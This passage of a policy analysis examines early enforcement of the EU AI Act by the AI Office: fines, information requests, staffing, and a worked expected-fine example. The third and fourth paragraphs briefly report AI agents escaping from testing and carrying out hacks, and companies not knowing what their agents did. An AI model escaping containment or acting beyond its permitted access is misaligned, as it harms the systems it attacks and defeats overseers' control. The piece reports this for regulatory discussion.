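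Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models itself and order changes. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million, while the maximum under California's law is $1 million.

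The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) describes two sets of requests. One covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data, a year after that duty began. Regulators can identify a failure to publish without a risk model.

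After AI agents escaped from testing in the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their first incidents before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But on 6 November the Commission sent them more questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own AI agents were doing.

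A better risk model could help officials judge whether the company should have foreseen the attack, though it would not have revealed an attack that the company had missed. The Code requires scenarios for loss of control, so the AI Office can ask what OpenAI and Anthropic had written in theirs. Jan and Charbel had called for a model of AI escaping from inside a company about eight months before the Hugging Face hack.

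Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers a model that a company is still testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who says the Act does not apply during tests, but does apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market. Some legal experts think the Act covers only models already on sale. The Code supports the Commission to some extent, since its signatories agree to assess risks during development as well as after release. But a voluntary code cannot extend the Act, and a court may have to decide. The obstacle here is an ambiguity that legislators left in the text, rather than a lack of research or political will.

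### Staff and political will

Even with excellent methods, a regulator needs staff to apply them. According to Soares, the AI Office has 145 staff, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The regulation and compliance team has about one person for each company that received a request about training data. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which would enlarge the office by about a quarter, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

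Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the AI Office should concentrate on the handful of companies that build the most capable models. Concentrating on so few companies would ease the shortage. The office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts, a scientific adviser from Oxford and a secure channel for whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

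National governments have been slower. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point for the Act, as Gao Ya (2026) reported for the Chinese news outlet Yicai. Naming an office requires no research, so the delay suggests a lack of staff or interest. The delay mostly affects the rules on particular uses of AI, because the AI Office supervises general-purpose models directly.

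Segerie also expects a lack of political will to limit enforcement. He thinks companies could plainly break the Act without facing meaningful penalties, and says there has been "barely any strong enforcement" of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The record partly supports him. The Commission issued its first fine under that law in December 2025, fining the social network X €120 million two years after opening the case. The case concerned misleading account badges, a poor public record of advertisements and researchers' access to data. Proving these violations required no new scientific method, so better research would probably not have made the case much faster.

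But the Commission is still enforcing its digital laws. In January 2026 it opened another investigation into X, over sexual images made with the company's chatbot, Grok. In July it announced an €890 million fine against Google under a separate competition law. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". The Commission began enforcing the AI Act a few days later anyway, though by late November it had only asked for information.

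Four months is too short a time to tell whether the AI Office will hold back even when the evidence is clear, as Segerie fears, or will want to act but lack reliable tests. The Commission's response to the missing summaries may be the best early sign, because the evidence there is simple and Touzet expects the first three to six months to set the tone for years.

An invented example shows how the two limits interact. Suppose a company with a turnover of €20 billion could save €50 million by skipping a proper risk assessment. The AI Office has a 50% chance of noticing the breach, a 30% chance of then being able to prove it, and a 50% chance of being willing to impose the full €600 million fine. The expected fine is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 × €600 million = €45 million, so the company gains by breaking the rule. If an agreed method of risk modelling doubled the chance of proof, the expected fine would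 rise to €90 million, and the company would do better to comply. But if the office had only a 5% chance of being willing to impose the fine, the expected fine would be just €15 million even if proof were certain.
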